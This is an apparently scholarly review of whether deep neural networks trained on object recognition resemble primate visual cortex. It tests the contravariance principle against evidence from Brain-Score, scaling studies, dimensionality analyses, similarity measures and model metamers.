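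How far these models fell behind depended on the difficulty of the images. When every object had the same position, size and orientation, V4 did as well as IT and human observers, and the older models came close. When objects could turn by up to 180 degrees, change size by a factor of 2.5 and appear anywhere in the frame, V4 and all the older models did far worse than IT. This fits Cao and Yamins's later warning about simple tasks. But Yamins and colleagues compared only how well the systems recognised objects at each level of difficulty. They did not build separate groups of networks for the easy and hard images and test which group's networks were more alike.

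High accuracy was also not enough to make a model resemble IT. The ideal observer, which receives the correct category of every image, predicted IT better than chance because many IT neurons respond partly by category. But it predicted IT significantly worse than the HMO model did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. Yamins and colleagues concluded that accuracy and a hierarchical architecture together produce a match with IT, and that neither is sufficient alone. For the contravariance principle, this means that a demanding task narrows the possible solutions only among systems that start from the pixels and have a limited set of ways to process them.

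Cao and Yamins also list untrained networks among the models that failed. The closest equivalent in the 2014 experiment is the group of 2,016 random designs, which varied widely in how well they predicted IT. Since all the small networks had random weights, they differed mostly because of their design.

### Does the network need labels?

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used RSA to compare 37 model representations with IT. The IT data came from electrodes in monkeys and from functional MRI in people, which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Both species saw the same 92 images of isolated objects. Models that categorised the objects better also matched IT more closely in which images they represented as similar, even within a single category. Two quite different ways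 of comparing models with the brain therefore gave the same general result in the same year.

The best model Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte tested was a deep convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. None of its layers reached the noise ceiling for human IT, although the last two they tested came close. To explain the human data fully, they had to reweight the layers and add combinations of units that separated animate from inanimate objects, faces from other objects, and bodies from other objects.

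Models that learned without labels missed these broad divisions. In IT, human and animal faces evoke similar patterns of activity even though they look very different, but none of the unsupervised models grouped them together. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte took this to suggest that a model of IT must learn from labels that emphasise the categories important for behaviour. But their evidence came from only one strongly supervised network, which was also deep and had seen over a million photographs, whereas the two other supervised models had learned from only 884 images. Its advantage could have come from the labels, the depth or the amount of data.

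Category labels turned out to matter less than this result suggested. In self-supervised learning, a network gets its training signal from the images themselves. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) describes a model that learns to represent different views of the same image similarly, and to keep them distinct from other images it has seen recently. Even without labels, the model learns similar representations for objects of the same category. It accounted for responses across the human ventral visual stream as well as models trained on category labels did.

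Because networks needed labels to learn, they had also been unconvincing models of how an infant's visual system develops. Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* that progress in unsupervised learning had largely solved this problem.

These later results fit the contravariance principle in one respect, since Cao and Yamins require only that the task be hard enough, not that it involve naming objects. But the results make it harder to tell which task is responsible for the match. If a network that names objects and a network that tells individual images apart predict the brain equally well, both tasks may be hard enough to force similar solutions. Or the architecture and the photographs may account for most of the match, whatever the task.

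### Early layers and early areas

A network's accuracy depends only on its output, but a resemblance between its intermediate layers and the brain suggests that it reaches that output in a similar way. The HMO model's third layer predicted V4 better than its top or bottom layer did, and each successive layer predicted IT better than the one before. In the brain, signals also pass through V4 before IT. The HMO search selected networks only for accuracy at the top layer, so it did not require a middle layer to resemble V4.

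The same order appears in other networks. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved with a stimulus-computable model of the ventral visual stream* reports that the first half of the layers in an object-classification network predicted V4 better than the second half did, and that the reverse was true for IT. The third pooling layer, which summarises the network's responses over small neighbourhoods, predicted V4 best, and a later layer at the start of the fifth block of convolutions predicted IT best.

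Stacking layers does not guarantee this order. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks that had the same architecture but different training. In most of them, the layer that best predicted V4 was higher than the layer that best predicted V1. The exceptions were an untrained network and networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles made from images or locate vanishing points. In all four, the same layer best predicted both areas. The order was weak for several other tasks that involve only two-dimensional image features, because higher layers predicted the neurons nearly as well as lower ones. Since the architecture was the same, these differences must come from training, so they are better evidence that the task matters than a correlation across different architectures. However, they concern which layers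 match which areas and do not show that harder tasks produce closer matches.

### Beyond 70% accuracy on ImageNet

Networks improved quickly after 2014, and Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) asked in *Brain-Score* whether the networks had also become more like the brain. They gave each network a Brain-Score, which at that time was the average of its neural predictivity for V4, its neural predictivity for IT and its score on the behavioural test. They tried many layers of each network and kept the best one for each area. A network could therefore score well without the ordered match, even if its best layer for V4 came after its best layer for IT.

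Schrimpf and colleagues found that accuracy and Brain-Score correlated at 0.92 among networks that named fewer than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They found no significant correlation among networks above 70%.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Brain-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best BaseNet | 47.6% | 0.652 | 0.592 | 0.256 | 0.500 |
| AlexNet | 57.7% | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0.488 |
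| Inception v1 | 69.8% | 0.649 | 0.583 | 0.362 | 0.532 |
| CORnet-S | 74.7% | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.544 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.9% | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.351 | 0.528 |

A correlation is harder to detect over a narrow range, and the accuracies above 70% span only about 12 points. The narrow range cannot be the whole explanation, because Inception v1, at 69.8% accuracy, had a higher Brain-Score than all four networks above 80%.

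PNASNet was 35 percentage points more accurate than the best BaseNet, one of a family of small networks that Schrimpf and colleagues built for comparison, yet it predicted both V4 and IT very slightly worse. Its higher Brain-Score came entirely from behaviour. Across all the networks, accuracy still correlated with IT predictivity (0.80 in the text, 0.72 in the accompanying plot), presumably because the least accurate networks also predicted neurons poorly. Many of the networks below 70% accuracy were BaseNets saved at various stages of training, so the strong correlation in that range partly reflects how long similar networks had trained.

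The best IT score was 0.606, below the recordings' internal consistency of 0.817, so there was still room for improvement. Even so, Schrimpf and colleagues warned that they could not tell whether the networks had really stopped becoming more brain-like or the data were too limited to show further progress. The neural recordings came from only two monkeys.

The contravariance principle strictly compares solutions within one architecture. The networks above 70% accuracy differed in both architecture and size, so the principle does not predict that raising the accuracy threshold should leave only networks that resemble cortex more closely. Greater accuracy can also make a network less like the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues compared PNASNet with people on 5,520 combinations of an image and a wrong answer. The two performed similarly on 61% of them, people did better on 35% and the network did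 better on 4%. Improving on the cases that people find easier would make PNASNet more human-like, but improving further on those where it already beat people would make it less so.

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues argued in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020) that modellers should use brain data to guide their designs. Their first example of success was CORnet-S, a shallow network with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's activity back into it. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues had tested many variants of this network in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* and found that recurrence was the main factor predicting both Brain-Score and ImageNet accuracy. A design feature that improves both accuracy and similarity to the brain will make them rise together, even if the difficulty of the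 task plays no part.

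## Does the match keep improving as vision models get better?

Schrimpf and colleagues could not say why Brain-Scores stopped rising once networks passed 70% accuracy, because the networks differed in almost every way. Gokce and Schrimpf therefore trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying network size or the number of training images while controlling the rest of the procedure. As network size and training data increased, the networks' mistakes became steadily more like those of primates, but the match with neurons levelled off at about half of the achievable maximum.

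### Six hundred networks under controlled conditions

Most of the networks were convolutional, including AlexNet, CORnet-S and several sizes of ResNet and EfficientNet. Gokce and Schrimpf also trained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to combine, and ConvNeXts, convolutional networks with a more modern design. They made 33 altered versions of ResNet18, a small network, with widths from a sixteenth to four times the original.

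The networks were trained on ImageNet or on EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects people encounter. The training sets ranged from one photograph per category to the full collection. The scores come from the Brain-Score tests for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour, each divided by the best possible score.

Gokce and Schrimpf then fitted a curve to the shortfall from a perfect score. The curve has the form E + A·C^−α, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The second term shrinks as C grows. The first term, E, is the part of the shortfall that no amount of computation would remove. With C in units of 10^13 operations, the fitted scores are:

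- neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55·C^−0.16
- behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4·C^−0.06

For a network trained with 10^19 operations, C is 10^6. Then C^−0.16 is 10^−0.96, or about 0.11, and the neural score is 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.11, or about 0.42. The same calculation gives the other entries in the table.

| Training operations | C | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 10^4 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
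| 10^19 | 10^6 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^21 | 10^8 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| No limit | – | 0.48 | 1 |

After 10^21 operations, unlimited further computation would add less than 0.03 to the neural score. The behavioural score has much more room to improve, but it rises slowly. Reaching 0.9 on this curve would take about 10^32 operations, a hundred billion times as many as in the third row. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested, so the behavioural limit of exactly 1 is best treated as a property of the fitted curve.

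Adding more data helped more than adding more parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts). The fitted limit was 0.44 for enlarging the networks while keeping the full training set, 0.46 for adding ImageNet photographs, and 0.48 for adding EcoSet photographs. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best use of ten times more computation is roughly five times more data and twice as many parameters.

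Scaling improved the match to behaviour the most, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1. We'd expect roughly this order if the task shapes the later areas most, but the comparison is uneven because the tests for V1 and V2 use textures instead of objects. Fully convolutional networks also had fairly high neural scores before any training, when their behavioural scores were almost zero, so part of the neural score comes from the architecture and not the task.

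With little data, the recurrent CORnet-S scored well, while vision transformers and ConvNeXts scored low and needed many images to improve. With enough data, all the architectures reached similar scores. Similar scores don't show that the networks converged in the way the contravariance principle predicts, because two networks that each explain half of the variance in IT might be explaining different parts of it.

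### Digits, scenes and objects

Gokce and Schrimpf also trained ResNet18 on other image collections. One contained 1.2 million images, about as many as ImageNet, but all were handwritten digits made by repeatedly altering a smaller set. Training on the digits barely improved alignment.

With the same architecture and a similar number of images but a far easier task, the resemblance to the brain nearly disappears. This seems to support the principle, but digits are also very unlike what a monkey sees. They have no colour, depth or background, so a network trained on them has no reason to learn about fur or shadows, however hard the task is. A cleaner test would keep the photographs and make only the labels easier.

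Results from the larger collections cast some doubt on difficulty as the explanation. Places365 has about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene, more images than ImageNet, yet networks trained on it fell below the curves for the object collections. A trimmed version of ImageNet-21k has about 11 million photographs in 10,450 categories, ten times as many categories as ordinary ImageNet. Networks trained on subsets of it fell close to the curves from ImageNet and EcoSet. If finer distinctions between categories forced networks into a more brain-like solution, we might have expected these networks to land above those curves, but there was no obvious improvement.

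Changing the training objective did not raise the plateau either. Gokce and Schrimpf trained ResNets with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same photograph. The neural scores flattened again while the behavioural scores kept rising. They also fine-tuned networks to withstand tiny image changes designed to fool them. This raised alignment, but the results stayed on the existing curve. They then tested 94 networks that others had trained, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, a large self-supervised model. These had learned from much larger and more varied datasets, but they reached the same plateau.

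### More accurate networks, worse predictions

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, examined the scores of 104 networks on three sets of IT recordings on the Brain-Score website. In all three, the networks that were most accurate on ImageNet were worse at predicting IT than some less accurate ones.

They then tested 135 networks on a different kind of recording, made with 32-electrode arrays in parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. The recordings covered two of these areas in one monkey and one in another. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but at many positions relative to the point where it was looking (256 for one monkey, 49 for the other). The responses gave a map of which parts of a photograph made the neurons fire.

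Using the new photographs also answered the objection that networks trained on ImageNet might do badly only because the test images are unlike their training images. A simple classifier could distinguish the standard Brain-Score IT images from ImageNet photographs with 98.7% accuracy. Its accuracy for the new photographs was 56.5%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

Linsley and colleagues cut each photograph into patches matching the positions and measured neural predictivity on the patches of a photograph left out of the fit. They could not estimate the noise ceiling from repeated presentations, so they used each neuron's highest correlation with any other neuron. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret but shouldn't affect the ranking much, since the ceiling was the same for every network.

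The trade-off appeared again in all three recordings. It applies to the best prediction at each level of accuracy, so a more accurate network didn't always predict the neurons worse. In the one pair of networks that Linsley and colleagues describe in detail, a small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons as well as a giant ResNet with 84.9%. The same trade-off limited vision transformers, self-supervised networks and networks trained on extra data.

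The maps suggest why. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and surroundings that go with faces, while the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

Linsley and colleagues tried to fix this with a training method called the neural harmonizer. In an online game, people had marked the parts of about 200,000 ImageNet photographs that helped them recognise the object. The harmonizer adds a penalty whenever the parts of the image that most affect the network's answer differ from the parts that people marked. Six networks trained this way predicted neurons' responses significantly better than the best ordinary network in every recording, though they still explained only 50–60% of the variance.

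The harmonized networks were between 69% and 79% accurate on ImageNet, so we can't tell from them what would happen to a network at 85%, but they do show that the architectures were capable of a closer match. The result is encouraging for the contravariance principle because an extra constraint brought the networks closer to IT, as Cao and Yamins would expect. It is also awkward because the constraint came from measurements of people, while the early results were surprising because networks resembled cortex without any such help.

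In a later paper, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre put the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% accuracy, where networks explained roughly half of the neural variance. They also tested hundreds of networks from a public library on a version of ImageNet that researchers had tested five people on. About 30% of the networks scored within the human range, and four did better than people. One of those four, EVA-02, from 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

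Linsley, Feng and Serre found that, among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data went with a better match. Among the more accurate ones, none of the properties they checked went with a better match, including the number of layers, the number of parameters, the type of architecture and the variety of the training data. They conclude that vision scientists can no longer rely on commercial progress to improve their models. They want researchers to train large networks on changing, interactive scenes, with objectives closer to those that shape animal vision.

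The evidence for a plateau is better than the evidence for a decline. Gokce and Schrimpf controlled how they trained their networks and found that scores flattened. Linsley and colleagues found a decline, but they mostly compared networks that engineers had built over a decade for other purposes. The more accurate networks also tended to be newer, larger and trained differently, and any of these differences could account for the decline. Both groups agree that above a moderate level of accuracy, getting better at recognising objects no longer brings networks closer to IT on these tests.

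### Have the recordings run out?

Perhaps the networks are still becoming more like the brain and the tests can't detect it. Too little data could produce the limit of 0.48, though noise alone would not, because the scores already correct for noise. The regression estimates a weight for each of many units from about 2,300 images, so even a layer that contained everything in IT might get a mediocre score. Feather and colleagues estimate that current models reach about 90% of the consistency between animals on the standard IT recordings, which also suggests that these tests may be unable to detect further improvement.

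*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) supports this explanation with a newer comparison. It tests convolutional networks and transformers, trained on images or video with a variety of objectives, against human visual cortex. Many of these very different models scored about the same. With linear prediction, the best of them predicted brain activity at least as well as one person's brain predicted another's in almost every area, so the test could no longer detect improvement.

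A stricter measure might separate models that linear regression cannot. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025), linear regression matched AlexNet to the ventral stream no better than to two other pathways in human visual cortex. A measure sensitive to the individual components of the response gave 0.187 for the ventral stream and about 0.05 for the others.

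Problems with the recordings can't fully explain the plateau. If they did, the plateau wouldn't be evidence for or against the principle. Limited data would blur the differences between good models, but it is harder to see why it would make the more accurate ones systematically worse. The harmonized networks also improved on the best ordinary ones, so at least those recordings still had something left to predict.

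### Is naming objects the wrong task?

A network that only has to name objects can discard much of what an animal needs. A cup has the same name whichever way its handle points, but a monkey reaching for it has to know where the handle is. Some evidence suggests that IT keeps this kind of information. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* compares many networks and finds that those whose representations hardly changed with an object's pose predicted IT noticeably less well. Networks generally did better if they kept properties such as pose and represented them separately from one another.

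Self-supervised networks train without labels and reached the same plateau, which is evidence against labels being the cause. Other features of the training could still be responsible, because SimCLR and similar methods, like supervised training, use still photographs and reward a network for ignoring certain changes.

Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective*, studied a different goal, understanding how the world changes over time. They used families of networks to predict hours of human neural and behavioural recordings. The abilities to recognise objects and to recognise motion without cues from appearance accounted for the organisation of the visual system. Both abilities emerged in networks that learned to understand the dynamics of the world.

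An earlier preprint, *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex* (2023), reached a similar conclusion about human cortex. Networks trained separately on the task traditionally assigned to each pathway predicted responses poorly, while a single self-supervised network predicted them well across all the pathways. That network's training also encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, so the broader objective may not fully explain the improvement.

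These results fit the contravariance principle quite well. Understanding how a scene will change is harder for a network than naming what is in it, and one demanding objective seems able to replace several narrow ones. But both sets of results come from human recordings, so they don't show whether such networks would score above 0.48 on the macaque tests. *Only Brains Align with Brains* also found no clear advantage for models trained on video, at least with measures on which most of the models had already reached the ceiling.

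The plateau is compatible with the contravariance principle if naming objects is the wrong task. As in the swimming example, pushing a network to be more accurate on ImageNet may then make it less like a monkey. But unless researchers specify the right task before seeing the neural scores, they can explain any plateau by saying the task was wrong.

### Photographs no animal has seen

In 2024, Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared 224 networks with human visual cortex in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, looking for networks that differed in only one respect. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses almost equally well, and so did networks with different objectives, such as learning from images alone or from images with captions. The training images made the largest and most consistent difference.

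Other comparisons also found that architecture made little difference, including the 2021 paper *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*. Studies agree less about the effect of the training objective. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, from 2026, cites earlier work in which both the training data and the objective often mattered more than architecture.

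The choice of training images affects the match even in brain areas that seem to specialise. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* concerns human areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. Networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture predicted responses better after training on broad collections such as ImageNet or Places than after training only on faces. Telling thousands of faces apart is also hard, so the advantage seems to come from the variety of the images.

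Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, most of them at Meta AI, varied the training images more drastically. They trained DINOv3, a recent self-supervised vision transformer, from scratch on ordinary photographs, satellite images or biological images, and varied its size and the amount of training. They then compared the networks with human brain activity measured by functional MRI and by MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. The largest networks, trained on the most photographs taken from a human point of view, came closest to the brain. Scale evidently still helps in some comparisons if the images are suitable.

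There is little direct evidence that training on more natural images would raise the plateau. Photographs collected from the internet may hold networks back, because they are still, well framed and usually centred on one object, while an animal sees continuous motion from its own height. But Linsley and colleagues point to networks trained on video from cameras worn by infants, which predicted neurons only about as well as networks trained on ImageNet, although they needed far less data.

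The effect of the images is a problem for the view that task difficulty explains the resemblance. A task that uses satellite images can be very hard, and success at it should narrow the set of possible networks just as success with photographs does, but it narrows the set towards different networks. Cao and Yamins can fairly say that the images are part of the task, and they do recommend natural ones. Even so, a network may resemble cortex mainly because both have adapted to the same kind of scene, and difficulty may matter less than the principle suggests.

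### Another way to recognise objects

The explanation for the plateau that would do the most damage to the principle is that highly accurate networks have found a different solution. Linsley, Feng and Serre used the maps from the online game to compare what networks and people rely on. The network that agreed best with people, a ResNet50 trained to resist deceptive changes to images, captured about half of the variation in the human maps. Agreement fell sharply among more accurate networks, which had begun to use background textures, overall image statistics and even labels that happened to appear in the picture. Vision transformers often relied on watermarks.

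A watermark helps a network classify a photograph only because of how the photographs were collected. Cao and Yamins could reply that ImageNet is not hard enough, since a network can succeed on it by using cues like this, and that a test without such cues would rule out the networks that rely on them. They could also reply that the accurate networks are often enormous, while the principle compares networks of a fixed size. Both replies are reasonable, but in making them Cao and Yamins would give up ImageNet as the standard example of a task hard enough to force a network towards the brain's solution, at least for networks of the size people now build.

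A milder version of this explanation is that good networks share a common core and add their own peculiarities to it. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions (directions in a network's pattern of activity) from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that many networks shared also best matched human visual cortex. Keeping only a network's ten or so most widely shared dimensions had little effect on how closely its pattern of similarities between images matched the brain's.

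If that is right, a moderately accurate network may already have most of the core. Any further accuracy would then come from features of its own that no neuron shares, and its neural score would stop improving, as Gokce and Schrimpf found. This would partly support the principle, because very different networks would have converged on the same core. But beyond that point, greater demands would make networks more varied, while the principle leads us to expect less variety.

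As networks grow, their mistakes on Brain-Score's behavioural test become more like those of primates, but the accurate networks increasingly rely on different parts of the picture from those primates use. Two systems can apparently make increasingly similar mistakes without becoming more alike inside. Under the contravariance principle, harder tasks should make this unlikely.

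## Could the match with cortex have another cause?

Cao and Yamins argue that a network could hardly predict the responses of neurons it was never fitted to unless it shared something important with the brain. But a high score could have other causes. A network might contain so many features that some combination of them fits the neural responses, or its architecture might produce much of the match before training starts. The result might also depend on which measure the researchers choose or which images they show.

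### Rich features and a forgiving regression

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that the networks that best predict IT tend to spread their activity over many independent directions. They measured this with effective dimensionality (ED). One first finds a layer's principal components, which are directions of activity ordered by how much the responses to different images vary along them. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these directions, then

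ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three directions with equal variance give 3²/3 = 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 10²/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction.

Elmoznino and Bonner compared 568 convolutional layers, most of them from two sizes of ResNet. Some of the networks were supervised (trained with labels), some were self-supervised (trained without them), and some were untrained, with random weights. For each layer, they measured its dimensionality on 10,000 photographs and how well it predicted responses at 168 sites in macaque IT, and found a strong positive correlation between the two. The correlation held within each group of networks, and also among networks compared at the same layer, where the number of units is identical. Human fMRI data showed a similar result, but recordings from monkey V1 did not.

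A small example shows why this could be a problem for the contravariance principle. Suppose images vary in 100 independent features, and IT carries ten of them in equal measure. Network A carries 60 features picked at random. On average, these include six of IT's ten, so a regression explains 60% of the variance in IT. Network B carries only 12 features, but six of them are IT's, so it also scores 60%. Half of B's features are shared with IT, compared with a tenth of A's, but the two networks get the same score because features that IT lacks don't lower it.

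In simulations along these lines, Elmoznino and Bonner found that dimensionality determined the scores when the models differed widely in it and already had a moderate tendency to overlap with the brain. So even on this account, a good model must share something with cortex, though it may be much less than its score suggests.

Rich features could also explain why networks that recognise objects better tend to predict neural responses better. Elmoznino and Bonner cite theories in which a network learns more components as its task and data become more complex. In their own data, training raised the dimensionality of the networks' features, and training on varied photographs raised it more than training on indoor scenes. A harder task might therefore improve the neural score by making the network's features richer, without reducing the number of possible solutions.

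This explanation has weaknesses too. The correlation also appeared with RSA, which involves no fitting and in which network A's 54 irrelevant features would lower its score. That suggests IT uses many dimensions, in which case high dimensionality is a real similarity between network and brain. Conwell and colleagues found no relationship between dimensionality and neural predictivity across trained networks of many designs. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that architecture changes a network's dimensionality for reasons unrelated to what it has learned, so only networks of similar design can be compared. That limits their explanation, but it still applies to the comparisons the contravariance principle makes, which are also between networks with the same architecture.

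### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights performs no task, so task difficulty can't explain any resemblance it has to cortex. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT than untrained ones. The untrained networks therefore accounted for about 64% as much as the trained ones (1/1.57).

The researchers then fitted the networks to the brain data, first by reweighting the principal components within each layer and then by reweighting the layers. This improved the match by a further 124%, more than training had contributed. Training on object recognition apparently gave the networks useful features, but in different proportions from those IT uses.

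Kuhn et al. (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched for architectures that resemble the brain even with random weights. The networks they found had higher brain alignment than networks trained to classify images, whether alignment was measured with regression or RSA. This result makes it harder to claim, as Cao and Yamins did, that untrained networks generally fail to predict the ventral stream well.

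The search selected these architectures for their resemblance to brain data, so the match is less surprising than one nobody was looking for. Kuhn et al. also report that the architectures selected to match late ventral areas became competitive classifiers once trained. Recognition may be demanding enough to constrain the architecture as well as the weights, as a defender of the principle could argue. But the principle holds the architecture fixed, so it would have to be extended to explain what the architecture contributes.

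Ordinary regression may also understate the effect of training. It gives the same score to a network with a unit that behaves exactly like a given neuron and to a network that can reproduce that neuron only by mixing thousands of units. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) therefore uses sparse regression, which limits how many units the prediction can use. Trained networks were generally easier to distinguish from their random-weight counterparts when the regression could use very few units. If this holds across more networks and recordings, training brings single units closer to single neurons, even where the usual score shows little difference.

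### Does the order of the layers rule out rich features?

Yamins and Nayebi reply to Elmoznino and Bonner by pointing to the ordered match between a network's layers and the brain's visual areas. They argue that if rich features were all that mattered, there would be no reason for each area to have its own best-matching layer, in the right order. They acknowledge that the pattern isn't universal.

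This is a good reply to the view that more dimensions are always better, since the layer with the most dimensions would then match every area best. But Elmoznino and Bonner also raise the possibility that each area has its own best dimensionality. When they fitted curves with a peak to their data, the peak moved towards higher dimensionality from V1 to V2 and from V4 to IT. They also found that dimensionality tends to rise with depth in the networks. If it rises from stage to stage in both cortex and networks, dimensionality alone could put the layers in the right order. This is speculative, and the V1 images were simple synthetic textures, but the order alone can't rule it out.

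The order in which network layers correspond to brain areas is also in dispute. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Sexton and Love mapped activity from particular brain areas onto a network's layers and checked how this affected the network's ability to categorise images. Even activity from early areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a high layer. If early areas corresponded to early layers, mapping their activity to an early layer should have reproduced the performance too.

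The comparison with macaque V4 gives Yamins and Nayebi better support, because the untrained network did not show the order that most of the trained networks did. But training also raises dimensionality, so researchers would have to compare trained networks of equal dimensionality to find out whether training or dimensionality is responsible for the difference.

Yamins and Nayebi also point to resemblances between single units and single neurons, which a regression that mixes units cannot produce. The best-known example is the Gabor-like filters that appear in the early layers of networks trained to recognise objects. Elmoznino and Bonner think such edge detectors probably emerge in most deep networks, including those with low dimensionality. If so, the filters are good evidence of convergence, but they do little to show that a hard task caused it.

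### One network, several scores

Soni and colleagues found in 2024 that different measures rank the same models inconsistently. Suppose, for example, that two measures give normally distributed scores that correlate at 0.7 across a large group of models. If we picked two models at random, the measures would differ on which is more like the brain about a quarter of the time.

A broad trend from very bad models to good ones could hold despite that much disagreement. The small differences between good models are much less reliable, and claims that neural scores have levelled off or begun to fall depend on those differences.

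The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that many popular measures are closely related, and that some are essentially identical. Some of the disagreement between them may therefore come from seemingly minor technical choices, such as the type of distance or whether to compare ranks.

Sampling a limited number of neurons can also make two identical systems look different. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) compares two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of the same animal. The true CKA should be 1 on average, but the usual estimates were far too low and depended heavily on the number of neurons. A corrected estimate was close to the true value even with few neurons.

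The same study compares regions across animals and finds a CKA of about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. On this measure, two monkeys have rather different IT representations, and a network that scored 0.3 would match a monkey's IT as well as another monkey's IT does. These results also fit the contravariance principle slightly poorly, because the animals are least alike in the area most closely tied to object recognition. Some of the drop may be because the electrodes were in different specialised parts of IT in different animals.

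One way to choose between measures is to check which ones track what a system can do. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a study in which Procrustes distance tracked networks' behaviour more closely than CKA did. Procrustes distance rotates one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. The choice of measure doesn't always matter. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, four people arranged images by how similar they looked. The ventral stream and networks trained on object recognition matched these arrangements best, both with RSA and with the paper's own measure, which is based on components of the response.

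RSA and CKA give more weight to features that produce large differences in activity. Elmoznino and Bonner defend this weighting, as Kornblith and colleagues did, and add that training tends to enlarge the directions useful for the task. *Representation Biases* cautions that networks can represent one feature more strongly than another because it is simpler or more common in the training data, even if both matter for the task. Two systems could then appear to match because they share the simple features, even if they handle the complex ones differently. If the complex features are what make a task hard, we would learn little from such a comparison about the part of the solution that the contravariance principle is supposed to explain.

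### Images that only the network recognises

Even a perfect score on a test set would not prove that two systems compute the same function. One system might compute a(x) for every image x, and another a(x) + b(x), where b(x) is zero for every natural photograph but not for some other images. An experimenter could not tell them apart with any number of natural photographs, including ones held back for testing. To find the difference, the experimenter would have to look for images on which the systems disagree.

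Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this with images called model metamers. They showed a network a photograph and recorded the activity at one stage. Then, keeping the network's weights fixed, they repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. In these networks every later stage depends only on the matched one, so the network gave the new image the same label as the photograph.

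If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should still recognise the object in the metamer. Feather and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose the object's category from 16 options. They didn't ask whether the metamer looked the same as the photograph, because people could notice differences that don't affect recognition.

People recognised metamers from early stages fairly well, but they performed close to chance on metamers from the latest stages of all ten standard vision networks. Many of these images looked like noise. The failures included the networks that ranked first, second and fourth on a neural prediction benchmark at the time. Networks trained without labels and two networks trained to recognise spoken words also failed. Changes to the training or the architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images. Some of those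 changes did not improve the networks' brain prediction scores, so the two tests must measure different things.

Feather and colleagues found, most importantly for the contravariance principle, that how well other networks recognised one network's metamers was a good predictor of how well people recognised them. They conclude that each network ignores some differences of its own, in addition to those the task requires it to ignore. Success at object recognition evidently leaves much about a network undetermined, and networks differ in those respects.

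Cao and Yamins could answer that they expect similarity only in respects that matter for the task, and that nobody needs to recognise noise. This is fair, but it limits what we can conclude from a neural score. The principle would also need an independent way to determine which respects matter, since otherwise its defenders could dismiss any difference between two networks as irrelevant.

People and networks also differ on images closer to natural ones. Linsley and colleagues describe an early experiment by Ullman and colleagues, in which removing a few pixels from a small image could make it unrecognisable to people, while networks such as AlexNet showed no such sudden drop in recognition. The experiment used very few images. *MAME*, a more recent study that uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, finds that people and networks agree well about high-level features but differ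 in low-level processing. That is nearly the reverse of what Feather and colleagues found, so the method of searching for metamers probably affects where the mismatch appears.

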